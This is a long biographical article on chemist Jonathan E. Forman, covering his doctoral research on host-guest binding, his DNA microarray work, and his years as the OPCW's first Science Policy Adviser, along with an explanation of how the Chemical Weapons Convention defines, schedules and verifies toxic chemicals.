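# Jonathan E. Forman: chemist and science adviser on chemical weapons

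## Forman's career in brief and the treaty he advised on

Jonathan E. Forman is an American chemist who was the first Science Policy Adviser of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that carries out the worldwide ban on chemical weapons. According to California State University, San Bernardino, he earned a bachelor's degree in chemistry there in 1990 and a doctorate from the California Institute of Technology in 1996. He then developed biological tests for a series of biotechnology companies before becoming an independent consultant. He joined the OPCW in March 2013 and left in January 2020. Since then he has worked as a science and technology adviser at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which is part of the US Department of Energy.

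Forman is no longer the OPCW's science adviser, though some speaker biographies written during his years there still present him as such. The Org's *Peter Hotchkiss*, an entry in an online staff directory, lists Hotchkiss in the post from April 2020. This is weak evidence, but an undated OPCW poster by Hotchkiss and Clapham on the organisation's scientific advisers also gives an OPCW address for Hotchkiss. Sources differ slightly on when Forman left. The World Affairs Council's *Jonathan Forman* ends his term in 2019, while Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and the International Science Council's *Dr. Jonathan Forman* both give January 2020.

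None of these biographies lists a science-policy post before 2013. That alone would be weak evidence, since short biographies leave things out, but the PNNL biography is long, and every publication it lists from 1990 through 2012 is on chemistry or biotechnology. Forman seems to have come to disarmament directly from product development.

### What the Convention bans

The treaty he went to work on, the Chemical Weapons Convention (the Convention), opened for signature in 1993, entered into force on 29 April 1997 and binds 193 countries, known as its States Parties. Each undertakes never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. As India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention explains in *Information About the Convention*, each must also destroy any stockpiles it has, the plants that made them, and any chemical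 weapons it abandoned on another State Party's territory. The Convention was the first disarmament treaty to combine a ban on a whole class of weapons of mass destruction with a system for checking compliance.

Such a ban is hard to write because many poisons are also useful. Armies used chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide as weapons in the First World War, and industry uses all three today to make ordinary products. A treaty could not ban every chemical capable of killing without shutting down much of the chemical industry, but if it banned only a fixed list, it would permit any poison invented later.

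The drafters dealt with this by making purpose part of the definition of a chemical weapon. Article II, as published by the OPCW, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its chemical action on life processes. The definition applies regardless of where the chemical came from or how it was made, so it includes poisons from living things, such as ricin from castor beans. Toxic chemicals and the precursors used to make them count as chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a purpose the Convention permits and their types and quantities fit that purpose.

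Article II names four groups of permitted purposes:

- industry, agriculture, research, medicine and other peaceful uses
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

The treaty's definition of a chemical weapon covers all toxic chemicals, with exceptions for permitted purposes, rather than listing forbidden ones. Whoever holds a chemical therefore has the burden of showing that an exception applies. In *What is a Chemical Weapon?* the OPCW calls the test of intent the "general purpose criterion" and the test of type and quantity the "principle of consistency". The second test matters because a state can always claim a peaceful intention. A few grams of nerve agent in a laboratory that tests gas masks are consistent with protective research, but several tonnes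 are not.

The definition also covers munitions and devices designed to release the chemicals, and equipment designed for use directly with those munitions. Each component counts as a chemical weapon by itself, even if a state stores the shells and their contents separately. The treatment of a substance can also depend on its use. Police may use tear gas for domestic law enforcement, but the Convention prohibits soldiers from using it as a method of warfare.

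Chlorine has been the hardest practical test of the Convention's definition of a chemical weapon. During the OPCW's investigation of an attack on the Syrian town of Douma, people kept asking whether such a common substance could be a chemical weapon. According to *What is a chemical weapon?*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, it is one whenever somebody deliberately releases it to harm or kill. The post explains that the Convention is worded this way to cover toxic chemicals that people may develop in the future as well as those already known.

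### The Schedules, declarations and inspections

Because inspectors cannot observe intentions and no organisation could monitor every toxic chemical in commerce, the Convention has an annex with three lists of chemicals, called Schedules. These identify where routine checking applies, though people often mistake them for a list of banned chemicals. A state may hold a small amount of sarin for protective research, for example, even though it is on Schedule 1. Chlorine is on no Schedule but counts as a chemical weapon when someone uses it as a weapon.

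The OPCW sets out the criteria for each list in *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019), an annotated edition of the annex. The criteria balance a chemical's danger against its commercial use. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have a history as weapons or a high potential to become them, and that have little or no peaceful use. It includes the nerve agents sarin, soman, tabun and VX, the blister agent sulfur mustard, and two natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. Schedule 2 covers chemicals, such as the incapacitating agent BZ, that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals, such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, that pose a risk and that industry may produce in bulk. All three lists also include precursors.

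Many entries describe a family of molecules instead of a single substance. The first entry in Schedule 1, for instance, gives a fixed chemical core with two positions where the attached group can vary. One position can hold any of four small groups, and the other any of a large range of groups with up to ten carbon atoms. Sarin and soman are two members of this family, and the Schedule also covers every other combination, including any that no chemist has made. The lists can therefore cover new chemicals, but only those that resemble the old ones. A poison with a new kind of structure would fall under the definition of a chemical weapon but escape routine inspection until States Parties changed the Schedules.

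Verification under the Convention begins when each State Party collects information about the listed chemicals on its territory and declares it to the OPCW. States must also declare many plants that make organic chemicals not listed on any Schedule. Inspectors then visit declared sites to check whether the declarations are complete and accurate. In *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*, the OPCW describes these visits as cooperative events, not investigations. By December 2017, inspectors had carried out more than 3,500 inspections at chemical plant sites. Alexander Kelle, an OPCW colleague of Forman's, gave that count at the Geneva meeting where Forman presented *Science, Technology and the Fourth Review Conference of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2017).

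The OPCW also monitors trade in chemicals. States Parties may send Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals only to one another. They may sell Schedule 3 chemicals to a country outside the Convention only if the buyer certifies the end use and promises not to pass them on.

A weakness of a system that starts from declarations is that a government can leave things out. In November 2026 the OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, said that its teams had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs discovered in Syria, part of an arsenal that the ousted Assad regime had never declared, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). For suspected cheating, the Convention provides the challenge inspection, in which any State Party can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another State Party, declared or not, at very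 short notice. The state to be inspected may not refuse.

### Who does what at the OPCW

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* sets up the organisation and divides its work. The States Parties govern it through a yearly Conference, where each has one vote and they try to settle matters of substance by consensus. If they cannot agree, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours to look for a compromise, after which a two-thirds majority is enough. An Executive Council of 41 States Parties supervises the work between these meetings. Its seats rotate within regions, and some in each region go as a rule to the countries with the largest chemical industries.

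The Technical Secretariat does the daily work, including the inspections. In 2018 it had around 400 staff from more than 80 countries, nearly a quarter of them inspectors. The Director-General runs it for a four-year term, which the Conference can renew once. Article VIII forbids the staff to take instructions from any government, so during his seven years there Forman was an international civil servant, not a representative of the United States.

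Paragraph 21(h) of the article requires the Conference to review developments in science and technology that could affect the Convention, and to direct the Director-General to establish a Scientific Advisory Board (the board). Because the treaty requires the board, no Director-General can decide to do without one. Paragraph 22 requires States Parties to take scientific and technological developments into account at the Review Conferences, held about every five years to examine how the whole treaty is working. Under paragraph 6, the OPCW must consider using scientific advances in its own inspections.

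The drafters likely wanted this because the legal obligations depend on whether a substance is toxic, whether it belongs to a listed family and whether a sample contains it. These are questions for chemists, and the drafters also expected the answers to change.

The board's role is nonetheless modest. Under the OPCW's *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011), governments nominate its 25 members and the Director-General appoints them to three-year terms, with at most two in a row. They serve as independent experts, not national delegates. They adopt their reports by consensus, and where they cannot agree on a conclusion, the report records the minority view. The reports go to the Director-General, who uses them to advise the States Parties. Any formal communication from the board to governments must go through the Secretariat. The board can comment on a proposed change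 to the Schedules, but only a State Party can propose one.

Forman's job as science policy adviser developed without a provision for it in Article VIII or in the board's terms of reference, which provide only for the Director-General to give the board administrative and technical support through the Secretariat. The World Science Forum's *Dr Jonathan Forman* (2019) lists him as both Secretary to the board and Science Policy Adviser. These roles put him between the scientists who wrote the advice and the officials and diplomats who received it.

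### An old treaty and a fast-moving science

States negotiated the Convention mostly during the Cold War, with the arsenals of that period in mind. Forman liked to show how much chemistry had grown since. In September 2015 he spoke to a workshop for diplomats at the OPCW's laboratory in Rijswijk, near The Hague. A slide from *Science, Technology and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Forman, 2015) plotted the number of substances in the main international registry of chemicals and marked the year the treaty opened for signature. The registry was growing by about 15,000 entries a day, or more than five million a year. In 2018 he put the output of scientific papers across all fields at around 2.5 million a year, and the number of patent applications filed in 2016 at more than 3 million.

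These numbers show the scale of the growth but are a poor measure of its danger, because nearly all of those substances and papers have nothing to do with weapons. On his next slide in 2015, Forman asked how applicable the growth was. Two years later he compared the advances with the allegations that the OPCW was then dealing with, which concerned chlorine, sulfur mustard and nerve agents. All of these were familiar long before 1993, which suggests that the new chemistry had not led to many new weapons.

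New chemistry does not make the ban itself obsolete, because the definition in Article II already covers any toxic chemical intended as a weapon. The details that support the ban do become outdated, including the Schedules, the inspection methods and the exact wording of the declaration rules. For example, the Convention requires declarations from plants where organic chemicals are "produced by synthesis", but manufacturers now make some of the same kinds of chemicals with microbes or enzymes. Whether plants that use these methods must make declarations has been an open question since 1999, and some States Parties hold that the phrase excludes biological processes.

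A scientist can explain why the distinction makes little chemical sense, but only the States Parties can settle it, and they mostly send diplomats to The Hague. Article VIII doesn't require delegates to know any chemistry. Judging by the OPCW's annotated edition of the Schedules, an adviser had to begin with the basics. Before the first nerve agent, it has three pages on how to read a drawing of a molecule, which explain that a corner with no letter stands for a carbon atom.

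## A chemist in the laboratory and in biotechnology, 1988–2013

Forman began doing research as an undergraduate at California State University, San Bernardino (CSUSB), where he took part in summer projects in 1988, 1989 and 1990. According to CSUSB, he also interned as a student with the coal chemistry group at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois and at the forensic laboratory of the San Bernardino County Sheriff's Department. In 1989 he won an American Chemical Society undergraduate award in analytical chemistry, the study of what a sample contains and in what amounts.

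His first two papers appeared in a journal for chemistry teachers. The first, which he published alone in 1990, was about making Liesegang rings, the bands of solid that form when one chemical spreads through a gel containing another. The second, published a year later with three co-authors, described a student experiment on measuring mixtures of chromate and dichromate. A 1993 paper on inserting dye molecules into clays, written with Carrado, Botto and Winans, probably came from the Argonne internship, since it has little to do with his doctoral research.

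### Ring-shaped hosts and the cation–π interaction

For his doctorate, Forman joined Dennis Dougherty's group at the California Institute of Technology, which studied how molecules stick together without forming permanent bonds. In enzymes and nerve receptors, a small molecule settles into a pocket that fits it, and weak attractions keep it there. The group built much simpler pockets. Forman's doctoral thesis, *Non-Covalent Interactions in Aqueous Media* (1996), is mostly about two ring-shaped molecules, hosts P and C, that can each hold a smaller guest molecule in the middle. Each host has two rigid, bent walls joined by two linkers, and charged groups on the outside that help it dissolve in water.

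Oily guests tend to leave the water for the cavity, which is also oily. Positively charged guests also experience the cation–π interaction, the attraction between a positive ion and an aromatic ring such as benzene. A benzene ring has no overall charge, but its two faces are slightly negative and its rim is slightly positive, so the faces attract positive ions.

The two hosts provide a good test of this attraction because their cavities are about the same size, but only the linkers in P contain benzene rings. The thesis compares a neutral guest with a charged one of the same size and shape. In host C, the binding energies were 6.0 and 6.3 kilocalories per mole, a difference about as large as the measurement error. In host P, they were 5.9 and 8.4, so the charged guest bound about seventy times more tightly. Host P also bound acetylcholine, a positively charged molecule that carries signals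 between nerve cells.

Many of these measurements came from the group's earlier work. Forman co-authored a 1993 paper on the cation–π interaction, with P. C. Kearney as first author.

### Why dilution helps to measure tight binding

Chemists express the strength of binding as an equilibrium constant, K. For a host H, a guest G and the complex HG that they form,

K = [HG] / ([H][G])

where the brackets stand for concentrations and [H] and [G] count only the molecules that are still free. A tenfold increase in K corresponds to about 1.4 kilocalories per mole at room temperature.

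The group had mostly measured K by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which needs fairly concentrated samples. If binding is tight and the sample is concentrated, nearly every molecule is bound, and the bound fraction reveals little about K. Suppose that the total concentrations of host and guest are both c, and that a fraction x of each is bound. The definition then becomes Kc = x/(1 − x)², which gives these bound fractions:

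| Total host and total guest, each | K = 1 million per molar | K = 2 million per molar |
|---|---|---|
| 100 micromolar | 0.905 | 0.932 |
| 1 micromolar | 0.382 | 0.500 |

At 100 micromolar, roughly the concentration of some NMR samples in the thesis, doubling K changes the bound fraction by less than three percentage points, which a small experimental error would hide. At 1 micromolar, the same doubling changes it by almost twelve points. Dilution does not change K, but it makes the bound fraction more sensitive to K. One of Forman's criteria for a valid experiment was that the samples cover a reasonable part of the range from 20 to 80 per cent bound.

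Circular dichroism made it possible to measure such dilute solutions. A chiral molecule differs from its mirror image, as a left hand differs from a right. The electric field of circularly polarised light rotates to the left or the right as the light travels, and a chiral molecule absorbs the two kinds of light by different amounts. An instrument records this difference, called circular dichroism, at each wavelength. Hosts P and C are chiral and absorb ultraviolet light strongly, so Forman could work with host concentrations of 1 to 5 micromolar.

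In one experiment he kept host P at 1.2 micromolar and raised the guest from 1.75 to 17.5 micromolar over six samples. The share of host molecules that held a guest rose from 24 to 78 per cent. A program by his colleague Richard Barrans found the single value of K, about 214,000 per molar, that best fitted all six spectra at every wavelength. An older method gave a separate estimate for each wavelength, and the chemist had to reconcile them. The program also calculated the spectrum of the pure complex, although every sample also contained free host and guest.

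For four guests with moderate binding, the new circular dichroism method agreed with NMR to within 0.1 kilocalories per mole. For host P, it raised the upper limit of measurement from about 8.0 to 10.5 kilocalories per mole, nearly a seventyfold increase in the largest measurable binding constant, K. NMR remained better for weak binding because it could measure values down to 3.5 kilocalories per mole, whereas circular dichroism had a lower limit of 4.5, or higher if the guest absorbed light at the same wavelengths as the host.

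The wider range let Forman compare two guests that differed only in whether they carried a methyl group or a trifluoromethyl group, in which fluorine replaces the hydrogen. The fluorinated guest bound more than a hundred times more tightly. Forman concluded that the fluorine atoms drew electrons away from the rest of the guest, which strengthened its attraction to the benzene rings of the host. Evidence from four other compounds counts against the simpler explanation that fluorine had made the guest oilier, since the same substitution increased their preference for an oily solvent over water by at most about threefold. The binding comparison rests on only one pair of guests. Forman, Barrans and Dougherty published the method and results in 1995.

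### The hosts' handedness and the guests' position

Mirror-image molecules give equal and opposite circular dichroism spectra, but a chemist has to work out which spectrum belongs to which form. Dougherty's group had inferred the handedness of the hosts' walls indirectly, partly from the known course of the reaction that made them. Forman sought more direct proof by attaching two identical, strongly light-absorbing groups to the building block of the walls. When two such groups are close together, their absorptions interact and the spectrum splits into a positive and a negative peak. The positive peak comes at the longer wavelength if the groups are arranged like the turns of a right-handed screw, and at the shorter wavelength if the arrangement is left-handed.

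He calculated the expected order of the peaks for 64 likely shapes of one mirror-image form, and in every case the positive peak was at the longer wavelength. The measured spectrum had the same order, and the other form's spectrum had the reverse. The two peaks should have been about equal in size, but one was six times larger. Subtracting the spectrum of the original building block reduced the ratio to about two to one. The mismatch in size does not undermine the result, because the order of the peaks determines the handedness. Handedness came up again at the OPCW, when the board advised on stereoisomers, molecules with the same bonds but a different arrangement in space.

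Circular dichroism also showed that host P changes shape to fit its guest. Flat guests shrank the peaks in its spectrum but left the pattern much the same, which suggested that the empty host already had a suitable shape. A ball-shaped guest changed the pattern markedly. In host C the difference was very slight, probably because its linkers do not contribute to the spectrum, so the method worked best for hosts whose linkers absorb light.

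Forman and the crystallographers Richard Marsh and William Schaefer had published an X-ray structure of a close relative of host P in 1993. It had the shape the group expected for flat guests, with a cavity of about 4.0 by 7.6 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). They had hoped to find a guest in the cavity, but parts of neighbouring hosts filled it instead, so they took the structure to show the shape of an occupied host.

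Forman used achiral guests, which have no circular dichroism of their own, to find how guests lay in the cavity. Inside a chiral host, such a guest can acquire a circular dichroism signal whose sign depends partly on the guest's angle in the cavity. Host fragments that had no cavity produced no such signal, which was good evidence that the guests were inside the host rings.

Three long dye molecules gave opposite signs in hosts P and C, even though the group thought both hosts held their guests in much the same way. To explain this, Forman calculated the sign for different guest positions and compared the results with experiment. The calculations suggested that guests generally lie where the cation–π interaction and the pull of the oily cavity together hold them most strongly. A crystal structure with a guest inside would have been stronger evidence. The calculations used idealised positions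 and aimed only for qualitative agreement, although further tests suggested that small shifts would not change the conclusions.

### Reading DNA on glass

Forman's industrial work also depended on molecules binding selectively to one another, but one partner was now attached to a surface. A DNA probe array is a piece of glass with many small patches, each carrying numerous copies of a probe, a short DNA strand of known sequence. In DNA, the base A pairs with T and C with G, so a strand from a sample binds best to the probe with the matching sequence. The user labels the sample with a fluorescent dye, washes it over the array and looks for bright patches. To read one position in a gene, the user can compare four probes that differ only in the base at that position. The brightest patch should identify the base, and further sets of probes cover the neighbouring positions.

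Neither CSUSB nor Pacific Northwest National Laboratory names the companies that employed Forman. At least one of his papers describes work with arrays made by methods that the company Affymetrix had developed, but that alone does not show that he worked there. In these methods, light removes a chemical cap from the growing strands in selected patches, and the next base attaches only there. Repeating this builds a different probe on each patch.

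In 1998 Forman, Mark Trulson and three others published a chapter on how stably DNA strands pair on such arrays and how well the arrays distinguish a perfect match from a mismatch. Mismatched strands also bind, but less tightly. In the simplest model, the fraction of probes that hold a strand is Kc/(1 + Kc), where K is the binding constant and c is the concentration of the sample DNA. Suppose K is 1 billion per molar for a perfect match and a tenth of that for a mismatch. At 0.1 nanomolar, about 9 per cent of the matching probes and 1 per cent of the mismatched ones hold a strand. At 100 nanomolar the figures are 99 and 91 per cent, so the two patches look almost equally bright and, as in the thesis, too high a concentration hides the difference in binding.

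Glazer, Fidanza and colleagues (2006), in *Kinetics of oligonucleotide hybridization to photolithographically patterned DNA arrays*, measured how quickly DNA binds. The team included Forman, Trulson and Glenn McGall. If θ is the fraction of probes that hold a strand, the simplest model is

dθ/dt = kₐc(1 − θ) − k_dθ

where kₐ is the rate constant for binding, k_d is the one for release, and K = kₐ/k_d. According to this equation, an array that starts empty fills smoothly until it reaches a plateau.

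The real arrays behaved differently. At 22 °C and high concentrations, a large amount of DNA bound quickly and then some of it came off. Glazer and colleagues tentatively proposed that the probes stood so close together that a strand could first bind loosely across two or more of them, and that competition for the overlapping sites then removed some strands. At 45 °C, binding levelled off and then rose a second time. These measurements show that the brightness of a patch can depend on when it is read.

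Forman and five of his six co-authors published a follow-up in 2007 on arrays with a porous silica coating, which has room for more probes. One coating had 17 times the surface area of flat glass and held 8 times as much sample DNA. A more open coating with larger pores had 26 times the area, held 11 times as much DNA and filled faster. In both cases, the amount of bound DNA increased less than half as much as the surface area.

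### Surface chemistry and patents

An array also depends on the layer that attaches the DNA to the glass. Forman and McGall received eight US patents between 2002 and 2006 for silicon compounds and ways to make and use them. Array makers commonly use silicon compounds called silanes for this layer, since one end of the molecule bonds to glass and the other can hold DNA. *Structure and Oligonucleotide Binding Efficiency of Differently Prepared Click Chemistry-Type DNA Microarray* reported that slides coated with the same silane under different conditions bound different amounts of DNA. Water can also break the bonds that hold the layer in place. This was still a research problem years later, when *Dipodal Silanes Greatly Stabilize Glass Surface Functionalization for DNA Microarray Synthesis* reported tests of coatings during 2 and 24 hours of contact with DNA in solution.

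Forman shared two more US patents, issued in 2001 and 2002, with C. F. Quate, Trulson and S. R. Manales for a method of detecting when two different biological polymers bind to each other. He also filed patent applications with P. Wagner and others on ways of preparing surfaces. In 2003 he, Wagner and A. D. Suseno published a chapter on how the surface and the printing process affect fluorescent images of arrays.

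### Reading genetic variants with inversion probes

In 2007 Forman, G. Karlin-Neumann and five others described a way to test many single-base differences between people's DNA at once. It uses molecular inversion probes, single strands of DNA that work as follows:

1. The two ends of the probe bind on either side of the variable base, which bends the probe into a loop with a one-base gap.
2. The user divides the sample into four portions and adds a different base to each. An enzyme fills the gap only where the added base fits.
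3. Another enzyme seals the filled loops into circles, and further enzymes destroy the probes that stayed open.
4. The user cuts each circle at a different point. This turns the probe inside out, so that its former ends are now in the middle, and the user can then make many copies of it.
5. Each probe carries a short artificial sequence, or tag, that binds to a known patch on an array. The patch identifies the variable position, and the portion that gave the signal identifies the base.

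DNA from someone who inherited a different base from each parent gives a signal in two of the four portions. The method reduces the mismatch problem of ordinary arrays because enzymes distinguish the bases and the array only sorts the tags. Designers can choose tags that differ greatly from one another and use the same array for any set of variants. A 2009 US patent application by Forman, Karlin-Neumann, P. Hardenbol and X. Miao also concerns methods for reading genetic variants.

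Besides DNA, Forman's industrial work covered immunoassays, which use antibodies to detect substances, and methods for capturing cells, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). The laboratory describes him as a technical lead for product development at young companies. He later consulted on chip-based tests, and at PNNL he returned to detection, this time for use in the field.

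## Running science advice at the OPCW, 2013–2020

In 2011 an expert panel recommended that the OPCW monitor developments in chemistry more widely. Two years later the OPCW appointed Forman as its first Science Policy Adviser. In *Preventing chemical weapons as sciences converge* (2018), Crowley, Shang and Dando of Bradford University describe the appointment as a response to concerns like the panel's.

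Forman worked in the Office of Strategy and Policy. He followed new research, explained it to diplomats and kept the Scientific Advisory Board in touch with scientists elsewhere. He later became the board's secretary as well, a post someone else held from 2011 to 2015. He was not one of the board's 25 members, so its consensus reports are not evidence of his personal views. In the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2018), the board called the adviser's role increasingly important. Its members knew the work well, but they were not independent judges of it because the adviser was also their secretary.

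### From a question to a decision

Some of the advice was requested by the Director-General, who was Ahmet Üzümcü until 2018. Between 2013 and 2017 he sent the board five requests, on subjects such as treating victims and storing samples. A sixth, on new types of nerve agent, followed in 2018. The board answered these requests between its regular sessions, which it held once or twice a year.

For larger subjects, the board organised a workshop or agreed with the Director-General to set up a temporary working group. A board member chaired each group, which included experts from outside the board. The group met several times a year for a fixed period and then wrote a final report. The whole board had to accept the report before it went to the Director-General, who published a response. The States Parties could read both.

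None of the advice was binding. The Secretariat could often act on advice about training or laboratory methods by itself, but advice that affected what governments must declare or what inspectors may look for needed a decision by States Parties.

Every five years the board also summarized its work for a Review Conference. Its April 2018 report drew on 27 meetings and workshops, which produced 32 reports and included 453 presentations by 201 speakers. The 289 participants came from 58 States Parties. Total attendance was 747, or about 2.6 meetings per person. The board consulted widely, although more than two-thirds of States Parties had no participants. These figures do not measure whether anyone used the advice.

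Three temporary working groups completed their work during this period. They studied verification, education and outreach, and the growing overlap between chemistry and biology. A group on investigative methods first met in February 2018. Christopher Timperley, a chemist at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, contributed to all three completed groups and chaired the board from June 2015. He and Forman wrote an article about the advisory process in 2018, and they also wrote papers with the rest of the board on new technologies and on isotopes. Veronica Borrett also contributed to the review.

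### The Rio workshop

The European Union helped pay for four workshops in 2016 and 2017: one in Helsinki on chemical forensics, one in Paris on medical treatment and emergency response, one in Rio de Janeiro on emerging technologies and one in Zagreb on chemical production. Forty-five people from 22 countries attended the Rio workshop on 3–5 July 2017, which Timperley chaired. Forman was on its organising committee with Cheng Tang, an adviser to the Chinese authority responsible for the Convention, and Mark Cesa, a retired industrial chemist and former president of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC).

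The organisers deliberately invited people beyond the usual disarmament experts. One group described cameras that record light from plants at many wavelengths, which might reveal that a toxic chemical had touched the leaves. Other speakers presented wearable detectors, drones that carry chemical instruments, and an automated laboratory that collects and tests water in remote places. Another project combined measurements of airborne gas with a model of how it spreads to reconstruct the plume from a 2016 fire at the Al-Mishraq sulfur plant in Iraq.

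Katarina Grolmusova, a chemist in the OPCW's inspectorate, explained why a good laboratory instrument may be of little use on a mission. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board's Workshop on Emerging Technologies* (2017), customs rules can delay equipment, and inspectors may have only a short time at a site. Impurities in their samples may interfere with the analysis, and inspectors must document who has handled each sample. Participants also asked about power supplies, set-up time and shipping weight. They concluded that the new tools were best suited to non-routine missions, emergency help and laboratory work, and that the OPCW should evaluate them under field conditions.

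Forman had made a similar point to diplomats three years earlier. In his briefing slides, *Science for Diplomats* (Forman, 2014), he showed microscopic stirrers that could help to neutralise chemical agents alongside the portable systems adopted for use in 2013, and asked whether such clever ideas were practical and effective. The board later advised the Secretariat to distinguish what a technology might do from what it had been shown to do.

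In April 2018 the board recommended that the Secretariat review remote and automated equipment for monitoring dangerous places and add suitable items to the inspectors' approved list. Üzümcü agreed two months later, in the OPCW's *Response by the Director-General to the Report of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2018), less than a year after the idea was discussed in Rio. The equipment still needed testing and approval before inspectors could use it.

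### Advice that needed no vote

The clearest practical success began before Forman arrived, so only part of it belongs to his period. A temporary working group had advised the OPCW to develop the ability to analyse biomedical samples, such as blood from people exposed to a nerve agent. The OPCW Laboratory began exercises with outside laboratories in 2009, and methods tested in those exercises helped confirm the use of sarin in Syria in 2013. The board continued to support the work, and the OPCW held its first formal proficiency test for biomedical samples in 2016.

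The Convention requires States Parties to declare which riot control agents they hold, but it does not list the chemicals that qualify. To qualify, a chemical must be absent from the Schedules and must rapidly cause irritation or disabling effects that disappear soon after exposure ends. The Director-General asked the board for advice on riot control agents in 2014 and again in 2017. The board examined 60 chemicals that people had used, researched or considered for riot control, and found that only 17 met the definition. Some governments had designated adamsite, an arsenic compound used in the First World War, as a riot control agent, but it was among the chemicals that did not meet the definition.

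Governments can use the board's list without a vote as a common starting point for declarations. The list identifies only which chemicals qualify as riot control agents, and police can injure or kill people with a qualifying chemical if they release too much of it in a closed space. Crowley and his two fellow scientists accepted the board's finding but therefore wanted States Parties to go further, with guidance on types and quantities and a ban on delivering riot control agents by such means as artillery shells and aerial bombs.

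Isotopes and stereoisomers posed a narrower problem. Chemists sometimes replace atoms in a molecule with a heavier isotope of the same element, for example to trace where the molecule goes. The labelled version may have a different number from the original in the main international registry of chemicals, and stereoisomers may have separate numbers too. The Schedules give registry numbers for many chemicals, so an exporter who checked only those numbers might wrongly conclude that the Convention did not cover a labelled version.

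In April 2016 the board advised that every labelled form and stereoisomer belongs on the same Schedule as its parent chemical, whatever its registry number. A list of registry numbers could not cover every scheduled chemical. In his 2014 slides, Forman put the registry numbers reported for scheduled chemicals at about 35,000 but described the number of possible scheduled chemicals as infinite, because some entries cover whole families.

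The United Kingdom included the board's advice in its guidance for companies that make, use or trade in these chemicals. Üzümcü encouraged other governments to do the same. The United Kingdom is the only named adopter among the 193 States Parties. This is a modest result, but the advice clarified an existing rule, so governments that already read the Schedules this way had nothing to change.

### Seventeen years to change a database

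During an inspection, chemists can test samples with a portable instrument that separates the chemicals in a mixture and breaks them into charged fragments. The time a chemical takes to pass through the instrument and the pattern of its fragments help identify it. Inspectors compare both with the OPCW Central Analytical Database.

The database originally contained only chemicals on the Schedules. This protected companies' secrets, because the instrument could not report on other chemicals at a commercial plant. It also suited routine inspections, which check that no undeclared scheduled chemicals are present.

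The restriction was much less suitable for investigating an attack. After sulfur mustard has broken down in the environment, a sample may still contain its breakdown products and impurities from its manufacture. Only 13 of the roughly 100 chemicals associated with sulfur mustard are on the Schedules, so an inspector using the original database might miss evidence that mustard had been there.

In 2000, the board recommended adding relevant unscheduled chemicals. The Executive Council received the proposal as a draft decision, the OPCW's *Lists of New Validated Data of Non-Scheduled Chemicals* (2017), and approved it that October. Inspectors had been handling samples from chemical attacks since 2013. In the 13 years before those attacks, the board's advice had not been enough by itself. The need to investigate them probably persuaded governments to act, though Forman and the board helped keep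 their attention on the proposal.

The decision also lets inspectors use the data on unscheduled chemicals only if the inspected state agrees. That condition still applied in 2025, when the Executive Council was considering more additions to the database, according to the OPCW (2025).

### The dispute over "produced by synthesis"

The board had less success on which plants governments must declare. It has long held that "produced by synthesis" should cover any process designed to form a chemical, including those that use microbes or enzymes. Forman's 2014 slides presented the case with a flow chart and a question mark after the word "synthesis". The chart showed one route starting from petroleum and another from biomass, with the chemical formed in a reactor or a fermentor. Both routes ended with the same kind of product.

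The working group on verification revived the discussion in 2015, and the Secretariat surveyed States Parties in 2016. In June 2018 Üzümcü reported that governments still followed different practices and that some had not given their views. He suggested considering the question as part of a wider review of industry inspections, which might focus on the highest-risk plants and exempt some others.

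The chemistry supports the board's reading, since a molecule is equally toxic however a company makes it. The case for more inspections is weaker, because the board found that biological processes did not appear suitable for making traditional chemical warfare agents, although they could produce toxins. A government could accept the board's definition and still doubt that inspecting many more biotechnology plants would be worth the cost. The question was still unsettled in late 2018, almost two decades after it first arose.

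### Science for Diplomats

Forman thought that scientists and policymakers often misunderstood each other because they treated uncertainty differently. An uncertain result can lead a scientist to a more interesting question, but politicians want an answer, and uncertainty can end their careers, he wrote in *Chemistry and Diplomacy* in 2015. To help the two groups talk, the OPCW started its "Science for Diplomats" briefings in 2014, usually held over lunch during meetings of States Parties.

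The June 2014 briefing included some basic chemistry. Forman compared hydrogen cyanide, which has three atoms, with the nerve agent VX, which has 42, and the toxin ricin, which is about 230 times heavier than VX. Later briefings covered chemical analysis, biological production, medical treatment and the method for choosing which plants to inspect.

Some of the briefings included demonstrations:

- In March 2017 the Australian ambassador tasted wasabi, which activates the same receptor in the body as tear gas.
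- In October 2017 a small drone carried litmus paper to a sample, to show how an inspector could take a measurement from a safe distance.
- In November 2017 delegates made ice cream by shaking the ingredients in plastic bags, which stood in for disposable bioreactors.
- In July 2018 delegates attached molecular models to posters of the Schedules and checked their answers with a phone app.

Forman also worked on written material for a wider audience. The OPCW's science newsletter began as an intern's project, and both scientists and policymakers sent in answers to its puzzles. In 2014, he and four co-authors, including Peter Mahaffy, a chemistry educator who worked with IUPAC, published an article about "Multiple Uses of Chemicals", an online teaching tool on how people have used the same chemicals for good and for harm.

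There is little evidence that the briefings changed decisions. In 2018 the board credited them with encouraging discussion and scientific awareness, and Üzümcü promised that they would continue, but both were judging a programme they helped to run. Neither the board's recommendation nor Üzümcü's reply offers stronger evidence, such as a comparison of what delegates knew before and after the briefings, or an example of a delegation that changed its position because of one.

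The timing of decisions also gives little evidence that the briefings influenced them. The OPCW held a briefing on chemical analysis in July 2014, and States Parties approved the database change in 2017, but the attacks in Syria explain that change at least as well as the briefing does. The ice cream session was part of a briefing on chemical production, and seven months later governments still disagreed about the term "produced by synthesis".

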